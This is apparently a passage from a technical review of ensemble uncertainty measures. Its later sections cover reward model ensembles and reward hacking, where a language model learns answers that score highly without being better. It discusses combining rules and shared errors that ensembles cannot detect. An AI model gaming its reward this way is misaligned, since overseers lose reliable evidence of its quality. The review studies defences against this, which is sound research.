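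Schweighofer and colleagues accept this, but still regard the mean entropy as the best available estimate of the noise for a given posterior. The estimate is only as good as that posterior. Equally weighted networks from separate training runs are not posterior samples, so the argument for using the mean entropy is weaker for such an ensemble.

A second objection concerns the use of mutual information to measure epistemic uncertainty. Suppose one person knows nothing about a coin and considers every probability of heads from 0 to 1 equally likely. The total uncertainty is 0.69 nats, of which 0.50 is aleatoric and 0.19 epistemic. A second person knows that the coin lands either always heads or always tails, and considers the two equally likely. The epistemic part is then 0.69 nats. Wimmer and colleagues argue that it should be lower for the second person, who knows more about the coin. They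 conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses rather than ignorance.

Both numbers correctly measure only how much learning the coin's true probability would help predict the next flip. For the second coin, it would determine the outcome, but the first coin's true probability might be 0.5, which would leave the flip unpredictable. High mutual information is therefore a good reason to want to know which model is right, but low mutual information doesn't show that the ensemble has much information about the coin.

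Mutual information can differ greatly from the amount of uncertainty that more data will actually remove, as *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) points out. If the unknown coin is fair, unlimited flips leave the total uncertainty at 0.69, and if it always lands heads, they reduce it to zero. The score of 0.19 is the average reduction over all the possible coins.

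Wimmer and colleagues also question whether epistemic uncertainty and noise should add up to total uncertainty. They argue that total and epistemic uncertainty should both be at their maximum before any learning. If the two maxima are equal, subtraction leaves zero for the noise, even for a fair coin. They suggest that total minus epistemic uncertainty is at best a lower bound on the noise. The standard split avoids the contradiction only because mutual information is not at its maximum under ignorance, which is the property they object to. No score on a common scale can meet all of these requirements, so the choice of score has to depend on its purpose.

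### Scores built from other losses

Recent work increasingly starts from that decision. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules*, define all three kinds of uncertainty through a loss. Total uncertainty is the average's expected loss if each member might be the truth. Aleatoric uncertainty is the expected loss of somebody who learns the true distribution before predicting, and epistemic uncertainty is the difference. Log loss gives the standard split, and other losses give other splits:

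| Loss | Total | Running example: total = aleatoric + epistemic |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss | $-\sum_k\bar p(k)\ln\bar p(k)$ | 0.882 = 0.712 + 0.170 |
| Brier score | $1-\sum_k\bar p(k)^2$ | 0.551 = 0.420 + 0.131 |
| Zero-one loss (1 for a wrong answer) | $1-\max_k\bar p(k)$ | 0.467 = 0.317 + 0.150 |

The 0.131 is the reduction in the Brier score from averaging, calculated earlier from the members' spread. The 0.150 comes from members 2 and 3, which give B the highest probability while the average gives A the highest. Under zero-one loss, the epistemic part is zero whenever all members share a top class. This holds even if one member gives that class 51% and another gives it 99%, because learning which member is right would not change the answer.

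With three or more classes, the choice of loss can change which of two inputs counts as more uncertain. An average prediction of (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) has higher entropy than one of (0.5, 0.5, 0), at 0.95 against 0.69, but lower expected zero-one loss, at 0.4 against 0.5. The zero-one ranking is the better choice for someone who cares only about wrong answers. With two classes, all three totals rank inputs in the same order.

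Kotelevskii and Panov's framework gives pairwise, forward and reverse versions of the epistemic part for any strictly proper score. For the Brier score, the forward and reverse versions are equal because squared distance is symmetric, so the pairwise version is exactly twice as large as either, 0.262 in the example. The objection about infinite values does not apply to the Brier score, because squared distances between probabilities are bounded.

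A single number also doesn't show which classes the members disagree about. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) uses a score with one term per class, the variance of the members' probabilities for that class divided by twice their mean. Dividing by the mean gives the same variance more weight in a rare class. In the example, A contributes 0.065, B 0.077 and C 0.004, for a sum of 0.146. The sum approximates the mutual information, here 0.170, when the members differ little.

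A language model's uncertainty can come partly from an ambiguous question. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (Vashurin, Seleznyov et al., 2026) divides aleatoric uncertainty in two. Specification uncertainty is the expected reduction in loss from learning what the user meant, and residual aleatoric uncertainty is what remains. Suppose "Who won the race?" could equally well refer to either of two races, and the model knows both winners. Its answer has an entropy of 0.69, all of it specification uncertainty, and asking the user which race they meant would remove it. If the user instead asks who will win tomorrow's race between two equal runners, the entropy is again 0.69, but all of it is residual. Both count as aleatoric under the standard split. In the paper's tests, specification uncertainty detected underspecified questions better than residual aleatoric or epistemic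 uncertainty did.

They also note that earlier work with a single fixed model used "aleatoric" for the part of the uncertainty that clarification removes and "epistemic" for the rest. They reject the label "epistemic" because an outcome can be random even when the question is perfectly clear.

*Uncertainty Quantification for Regression using Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) shows that the approach extends to predictions of a number. With squared error, total uncertainty is the variance of the mixture, and its two terms, given earlier, are the aleatoric and epistemic parts. Entropy is more awkward because it depends on the unit of measurement and can be negative. A normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres has an entropy of −0.88 nats, but the same distribution in centimetres has an entropy of 3.72 nats. Changing the unit shifts the total and aleatoric parts equally, so the mutual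 information stays the same.

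## Deciding when to trust a prediction

Suppose a system answers when its confidence is at least 80% and otherwise refers the case to a person. In the running example, member 1 gives class A a probability of 0.90, so a system that runs only member 1 answers A. The equal-weight average gives A only 0.53, so a system that averages all three members refers the case. If the system instead draws one member at random for each prediction, it answers A one time in three on average and refers the case otherwise.

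A threshold of 80% makes sense if a referral is a fifth as bad as a wrong answer. Let p be the probability that the answer is right, L the loss from a wrong answer and R the loss from a referral. The expected loss from answering is (1 − p)L, which is less than R when p is above 1 − R/L. This rule needs calibrated confidence. Averaging lowers confidence, as Rahaman and Thiery showed, so anyone who replaces a single network with an ensemble and keeps the old threshold will usually refer more cases, even if the ensemble makes fewer mistakes.

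Recalibrating the average solves this problem if there are enough validation data. Another option is to decide what share of cases people can review, say 20%, and refer the most uncertain 20% to them. Then only the ranking of the cases matters, so entropy, mutual information or any other uncertainty score can replace confidence.

### How to grade an uncertainty score

In selective prediction, the classifier answers only the inputs with the lowest uncertainty. One tests an uncertainty score for this use by ranking the test inputs by their scores and computing the accuracy on the most certain half, then on larger shares up to the whole test set. Plotting accuracy against the share gives the accuracy-rejection curve. The area under the curve, divided by the width of the range of shares, is the mean accuracy over those shares.

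Suppose a classifier gets eight of ten inputs right and the score ranks its two errors as the most uncertain. Accuracy is then 100% on the five, six, seven or eight most certain inputs, 89% on nine and 80% on all ten, for a mean of 94.8%. A random ranking has an expected accuracy of 80% at every share, so its expected area equals the classifier's accuracy. A large area can therefore come from a good predictor, a good score or both.

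Error detection concerns only how well the uncertainty score separates wrong answers from right ones. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Random scores give 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If the two errors in the example had the highest and third-highest uncertainty, 15 of the 16 pairs of a wrong and a right answer would be in the correct order, giving an AUROC of 0.94. The number of errors does not affect this measure, so a poor classifier whose errors are easy to detect can get a higher value than a good one with subtle errors.

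Researchers use the same area to grade how well a score detects unfamiliar inputs. The score should be higher for inputs from another source, such as house numbers shown to a network that learned to recognise animals and vehicles. None of those classes is correct for a house number, so this test can't show whether the score tracks the correctness of predictions.

### Ten networks and three predictors

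Schweighofer and colleagues used these tests to find which of their nine measures works best with which predictor. They trained ten ResNet-18 networks on each of four image datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN (house numbers) and Tiny-ImageNet (200 kinds of object). The fixed member was the first of the ten. The average and the fresh draw weighted all ten equally. They repeated the experiment five times.

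The table gives the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, in per cent, for shares from 50% to 100%, averaged over the four datasets. The two "total" scores compare the predictor with each possible model in turn.

| Score | Fixed member | Average | Fresh draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed member's entropy | 87.50 | 89.20 | 87.61 |
| Fixed member's total | 88.24 | 89.46 | 87.96 |
| Entropy of the average | 88.12 | 90.23 | 88.79 |
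| Average's total | 88.22 | 90.30 | 88.90 |
| Members' mean entropy | 87.95 | 90.11 | 88.63 |
| Mutual information | 88.12 | 90.07 | 88.75 |
| Expected pairwise divergence | 87.85 | 89.78 | 88.48 |
| Random ranking (baseline) | 79.67 | 83.02 | 80.53 |

The best score depends on the predictor. For the fixed member, it is that member's own total uncertainty. For the average and the fresh draw, it is the average's total uncertainty, which makes sense because the two have the same total, as the last section showed.

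Schweighofer and colleagues conclude that the score should match the model that predicts, but the table supports this more strongly in one direction than in the other. Scoring the average's predictions with the fixed member's total lowers the area by 0.84 points, far more than the standard deviation between runs (at most 0.11). Scoring the fixed member's predictions with the average's total lowers it by only 0.02, well within that variation. The average's total is therefore a safe choice for all three predictors in this experiment.

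The choice of predictor matters more than the choice of score. Even with the worst score in the study, the average has an area of 88.63, which is higher than the fixed member's area with its best score. Anyone who can run ten networks to score a prediction should normally use all ten to make it.

Better scores are still possible. For a predictor with accuracy a above ½, a perfect ranking would give an area of $2(a-\tfrac12-a\ln a)$, or 96.9% for the average. The true maximum is somewhat lower because accuracy differs between the datasets. The best score therefore achieves at least half of the possible improvement over a random ranking.

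### An unexplained gap

The baseline for a fresh draw is 0.86 points higher than the baseline for a fixed member, with standard deviations of 0.10 or less for both. This is puzzling because a fixed member chosen without regard to its accuracy should be as accurate on average as a fresh draw, as Schweighofer and colleagues say. To produce this gap, the fixed member (the first network) would have to be about 0.96 points less accurate than the mean of the other nine, averaged over all the runs and datasets. The paper's appendix doesn't explain such a difference, and the paper's first version, from 2024, describes single draws from a deep ensemble as equally accurate.

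The fresh draw's larger area, 88.90 against 88.24, is poor evidence that drawing a new member each time helps. The areas differ by less than the baselines do, so the drawn networks' better accuracy could account for the whole difference. Comparisons within a column are safer because the predictor stays the same.

### When one network is special

The appendix repeats the test with two other sources of members, dropout and a last-layer Laplace approximation. Both produce random variants of one trained network, and the fixed member is the original network. The table gives each predictor's best area, with the baseline in brackets.

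| Source of members | Fixed member | Average | Fresh draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate training runs | 88.24 (79.67) | 90.30 (83.02) | 88.90 (80.53) |
| Laplace approximation | 87.59 (79.72) | 87.44 (79.36) | 85.26 (76.56) |
| Dropout | 87.15 (78.75) | 87.42 (79.30) | 85.22 (76.36) |

A fresh draw now does clearly worse than the fixed member because each draw is a degraded copy of it. Averaging the draws recovers most of the lost accuracy but hardly improves on the fixed member.

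The advice to match the score to the predictor also fails here. The best score treats the original network as the predictor, whichever model makes the prediction. For the Laplace approximation, even the original network's plain entropy ranks the average's predictions better than the average's own entropy does (87.35 against 86.96). Schweighofer and colleagues attribute this to the samples' dependence on the original network. When members are trained separately, none has a special role, so no single member's uncertainty is as informative as the whole ensemble's.

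Error detection gave much the same results as selective prediction. The average's total uncertainty was again the best score for predictions made by the average and by a fresh draw from the deep ensemble. For predictions made by the fixed member, the best score was that member's mean divergence from the ensemble members, without its own entropy added. Ensembles of two other network designs showed no major differences.

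### Unfamiliar images

Schweighofer and colleagues tested how well uncertainty measures detect unfamiliar inputs, using 16 pairings of a familiar dataset with an unfamiliar one. The entropy of the average and the average's total uncertainty did best overall. A measure of epistemic uncertainty, which reflects disagreement between the networks, came first in only one pairing, with Tiny-ImageNet as the familiar dataset and house numbers as the unfamiliar one. In textbook theory, disagreement should work better than entropy. The networks should give different answers on unfamiliar inputs because the training data do not constrain them there, while entropy mixes this effect with ordinary noise.

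The datasets appear to contain little noise. If nearly every training image has a clear label, high entropy alone is a sign that an image is unusual, but disagreement scores miss unusual images when all the members are unsure in the same way.

The choice of score also matters more on unfamiliar data. Many of the scores rank CIFAR-10 test images in nearly the same order, but most of the rankings have little in common on photographs of scenes from another collection. A score that works well on familiar images may therefore work poorly on unfamiliar ones.

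Disagreement between members works better as a signal when the images have changed moderately. On CIFAR-10 images corrupted in 15 ways at five levels of severity, the deep ensemble's epistemic scores distinguished corrupted images from clean ones better than its total and aleatoric scores at intermediate levels. At the highest level, all three did about equally well. This advantage also depends on the members. With the Laplace approximation, total and aleatoric scores were better than epistemic scores at every level.

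An earlier experiment by the same group is a stronger counterexample. In 2023, Schweighofer and colleagues tested classifiers on ImageNet-O, which contains objects outside the classifiers' classes, and ImageNet-A, which contains natural photographs that mislead classifiers. The table gives the AUROC for separating these images from ordinary ones.

| Images and source of members | Entropy of the average | Mutual information | Pairwise divergence |
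|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-O, sampling chain | 0.609 | 0.675 | 0.689 |
| ImageNet-O, dropout | 0.631 | 0.682 | 0.720 |
| ImageNet-O, several last layers | 0.600 | 0.561 | 0.605 |
| ImageNet-O, separate networks | 0.703 | 0.717 | 0.718 |
| ImageNet-A, sampling chain | 0.677 | 0.785 | 0.792 |
| ImageNet-A, dropout | 0.795 | 0.829 | 0.860 |
| ImageNet-A, several last layers | 0.819 | 0.694 | 0.813 |
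| ImageNet-A, separate networks | 0.887 | 0.890 | 0.880 |

One of the two disagreement scores beats entropy in seven of the eight rows, though the margin is tiny in three of them. Much of the contrast with the 16 pairings probably arises because both image sets consist of photographs that had fooled an ordinary classifier, often with high confidence. They therefore include few images that entropy would catch easily. With separate networks, the kind of ensemble used in the later experiments, all the scores are close together.

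The best score for detecting deliberate attacks also depends on the attack. Schweighofer and colleagues made small changes to correctly classified images until the fixed member gave a wrong answer. After a simple one-step attack, total and aleatoric scores detected the altered images best. A stronger, multi-step attack made the fixed member more confident than it had been on the originals, so its entropy detected the altered images worse than chance. The average became slightly less confident on the same images, and the disagreement scores detected them best. A system that relies on one member's confidence is especially vulnerable to an attacker who has access to that member.

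### Choosing which examples to label

Active learning uses uncertainty to choose which unlabelled examples to label next. Mutual information seems ideal for this, because a new label should help most where the members disagree and very little where the outcome is pure noise. Schweighofer and colleagues tested mutual information with ensembles of five small networks, retrained after every round of labelling.

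The MNIST experiment started with 20 labelled images of handwritten digits and added the five most uncertain images in each round. Mutual information was the best of the epistemic scores, but the entropy of the average did equally well. The expected pairwise divergence and the reverse mutual information did worst. Until the training set reached about 100 images, choosing at random worked better than using any of the scores, presumably because networks trained on so few images don't give useful uncertainty estimates.

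The experiment on Fashion-MNIST, a harder collection of clothing images, started with 1,000 images and added 15 per round. Both the entropy of the average and the members' mean entropy beat all three epistemic scores, and after about 1,500 images even choosing at random was slightly better than those three. The mean entropy's result is surprising because it is supposed to measure noise that more labels cannot remove. But Wimmer and colleagues found that the mean entropy falls as the training set grows, so in practice it must contain some uncertainty that data can reduce.

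Results from two small image collections are not enough to answer the question, and the evidence from language models is mixed. The sampling methods that Samplawski and colleagues tested chose better examples to label than a single recalibrated network did. For reward models, however, Gleave and Irving (2022) found that ensemble-based active learning was no better than random selection. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) reports that Gleave and Irving also found that the ensemble's estimated epistemic uncertainty was only weakly related to its actual error.

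### Combining reward models

A reward model is a network that scores a language model's answers. People compare pairs of answers, and the reward model learns to give the preferred one a higher score. The language model then trains to write answers with high scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its original behavior. Because the reward model makes mistakes, the language model can learn to write answers that score highly without being any better, which researchers call reward hacking.

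Training against a reward model selects for answers with high scores, so it favors answers that the model overrates. Even rare scoring errors can therefore do a lot of damage, whereas a classifier's test images come from a fixed collection and aren't selected by their scores.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) proposed training several reward models and compared three rules for combining their scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The example below uses three reward models and a multiple of 0.1.

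| Answer | Scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.1 × variance | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Fools one model | 12, 5, 4 | 7 | 4 | 5.1 | 4.5 |
| Fools all three | 8, 8, 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 3 |

Given only the first two answers, the mean picks the one that a single member scores too highly, while the other two rules pick the sound one. Coste and colleagues point out that the mean does not stop the language model from exploiting one member that overestimates. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) likewise describes how training on the mean score quickly finds answers that some members, but not all, score too highly. But if the third answer is available, all three rules pick it.

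A fourth rule, which Ramé and colleagues proposed for reward models in 2024, is to average the members' parameters and score answers with the single merged network. *UMM-RM* (2025) credits this with making scores more reliable on unfamiliar inputs. But merging discards the spread of the members' scores, so people can no longer take the lowest score or penalise disagreement. They can keep the spread without using several full networks by giving one shared network several output layers or several low-rank adapters. *UMM-RM* cites a comparison in which the adapters were more effective against reward hacking. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) instead trains one model to estimate both a score and its uncertainty.

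### One formula for three rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the mean, the lowest score and the penalty from a single formula. Imagine an opponent who may change the members' weights from 1/M to some other distribution Q in order to lower the combined score, but who pays β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence of Q from the equal weights. The opponent does best with weights proportional to $e^{-r_m/\beta}$, where $r_m$ is member m's score, and the result is

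$$\tilde r=\min_Q\Big\{\sum_m Q_m r_m+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\Vert\,\text{equal weights})\Big\}=-\beta\ln\Big(\frac1M\sum_m e^{-r_m/\beta}\Big)$$

If β is very large, the penalty for changing the weights is too high and the result is the mean. If β is very small, the opponent puts all the weight on the lowest score. For the scores 12, 5 and 4, the formula gives 6.42 with β = 10 and 4.79 with β = 1. The formula belongs to the same family as the power means for probabilities, because if each score is the logarithm of a positive number, $\tilde r$ is the logarithm of those numbers' power mean of order −1/β.

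If the possible scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the formula becomes exactly $\mu-\sigma^2/2\beta$, which is the penalty rule. For other distributions, the penalty can be far too large. With β = 1, it combines the scores 12, 5 and 4 into −2.5, which is lower than any of them. Small ensembles also give poor estimates of the variance, with a typical error of about 71% for five members. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the penalty as the default for small ensembles, because the exact formula depends heavily on any single low score.

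One suggestion is to use the ensemble's mean score when a strong penalty keeps the language model close to its original behavior, and the lowest score when a reward model could be wrong by any amount. The lowest score can do worse than the mean in small or correlated ensembles, possibly because it ignores the rest of the distribution.

Averaging over a posterior does not by itself produce this caution. Hahami and colleagues show that a standard Bayesian treatment leads to the same formula with the signs reversed, $\beta\ln(\frac1M\sum_m e^{r_m/\beta})$, so disagreement raises the score. With β = 10, the answer that one model overrates would get 7.67, above its mean of 7. Pessimism is a separate choice, and it makes sense here because the training searches for overrated answers.

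### Do the rules differ in practice?

Hahami and colleagues report no experiments, but Afrin and Shihab compared several rules directly. A small language model wrote 32 solutions to each of 120 test problems from GSM8K, the collection of school mathematics problems. Each rule combined the scores of five models and picked the solution with the highest result. The paper gives proportions, which correspond to these numbers of correct choices:

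| Rule | Correct solutions out of 120 |
|---|---|
| Best single scoring model | 9 |
| Weights from CARE, which models influences common to all scorers | 11 |
| Mean | 12 |
| Lowest score | 13 |
| Penalty for disagreement | 13 |
| Weights fitted to the covariance of the errors | 13 |
| Perfect choice | 44 |

No rule for combining the scores differed reliably from the plain mean, although three beat it by one problem. The mean did slightly better than a single model. It chose correctly on about three more problems than the five models did on average, and it overstated the quality of the chosen solutions by less.

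The test is limited because the language model solved only about 3% of the problems in a single attempt, and choosing among 32 solutions optimizes the scores much less strongly than training does. A cautious rule might help more with a stronger search. But every rule missed at least 31 of the 44 problems that had a correct solution available, so the choice of rule was a small part of the difficulty.

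### Errors that all the members share

Earlier work had found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) analysed several real cases that ensembles did not prevent. They compared reward models that differed from pretraining onwards with ones that differed only in their fine-tuning. According to Afrin and Shihab, the differences from pretraining were more useful, but all members still shared some failures.

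Suppose an answer has true quality q, and member m gives it the score $q+c+u_m$, where c is an error common to all the members and $u_m$ is that member's own error. The rules then give:

- Mean: $q+c+\bar u$
- Lowest score: $q+c+\min_m u_m$
- Penalty for disagreement: $q+c+\bar u-\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(u)$
- Fitted weights that sum to 1: $q+c+\sum_m w_mu_m$

Each rule changes only the part of the error that comes from the members' individual errors, and leaves the shared part, c, unchanged. Averaging the members' parameters doesn't remove c either. When those parameters are close together, the merged network's score is approximately the mean of the members' scores, so it contains the same c. Fitted weights can reduce a shared error only if some members have less of it than others. Classifiers have the same problem: if all the members make the same wrong prediction, so does every average of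 their predictions.

Partly shared errors limit the value of adding members. If each of M members has an error with variance σ², and the average correlation between two members' errors is ρ, then the error of the mean score has variance

$$\sigma^2\Big(\frac1M+\frac{M-1}{M}\rho\Big)$$

If $M$ members have equal error variance and every pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, their average has the same error variance as the average of $M/(1+(M-1)\rho)$ independent members. With $\rho = 0.5$, four members are equivalent to 1.6 independent ones and a hundred to 1.98, and the number never exceeds two however many members are added. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, four reward models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. They also cite work from 2025 and 2026 that found correlated errors across large language models from different families, including a study by Kohli in which a panel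 of nine judges was equivalent to about two independent votes.

If the members have no constant offsets from one another, the expected variance of their scores around their mean is $\sigma^2(1-\rho)(M-1)/M$. As the error correlation ρ approaches 1, this disagreement falls to zero, while the error of the mean score rises to that of a single member. Members that agree closely may therefore all be right or all be wrong in the same way.

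Searching for high scores makes the remaining error worse. Afrin and Shihab prove that if the language model writes K answers and the system keeps the one with the highest mean score, then on average that score exceeds the answer's true quality by at most $\sqrt{2v\ln K}$, where v is the variance of the mean score's error. The proof assumes that large errors are no more common than under a bell curve and that the scores have no constant offset. For σ = 1 and ρ = 0.5, the bounds are as follows.

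| Reward models | 32 answers | 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| One | 2.63 | 3.72 |
| Four | 2.08 | 2.94 |
| Unlimited | 1.86 | 2.63 |

By this measure, searching 1,000 answers instead of 32 cancels the whole benefit of an unlimited ensemble.

An error that all ensemble members fully share cannot be detected from their scores alone. Each score is the true quality plus that member's error, so adding an amount to an answer's true quality and subtracting it from every member's error leaves the scores unchanged, even if the amount varies from answer to answer. For example, if every reward model overrates long answers by the same amount, the scores are the same as if long answers were better by that amount.

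Detecting an error that all the members share requires outside evidence, such as human judgements or solutions that a program can check. Another learned judge is a weaker check, because its own mistakes can't be distinguished from a shared error by the members. Afrin and Shihab compared two outside judges from different model families. The judges' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on the mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended questions, so the estimated error on the latter depended heavily on which judge was used as the standard.

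A useful guarantee needs a lot of data, even when answers can be checked. Afrin and Shihab derived an upper limit on the variance of the combined score's error and computed it from 80 mathematics problems with two solutions each. The median estimate of the variance was 0.017, but the allowance for the small sample was about 0.61, which made the limit useless. They calculate that reducing the allowance to the size of the variance would take about 100,000 pairs of solutions.
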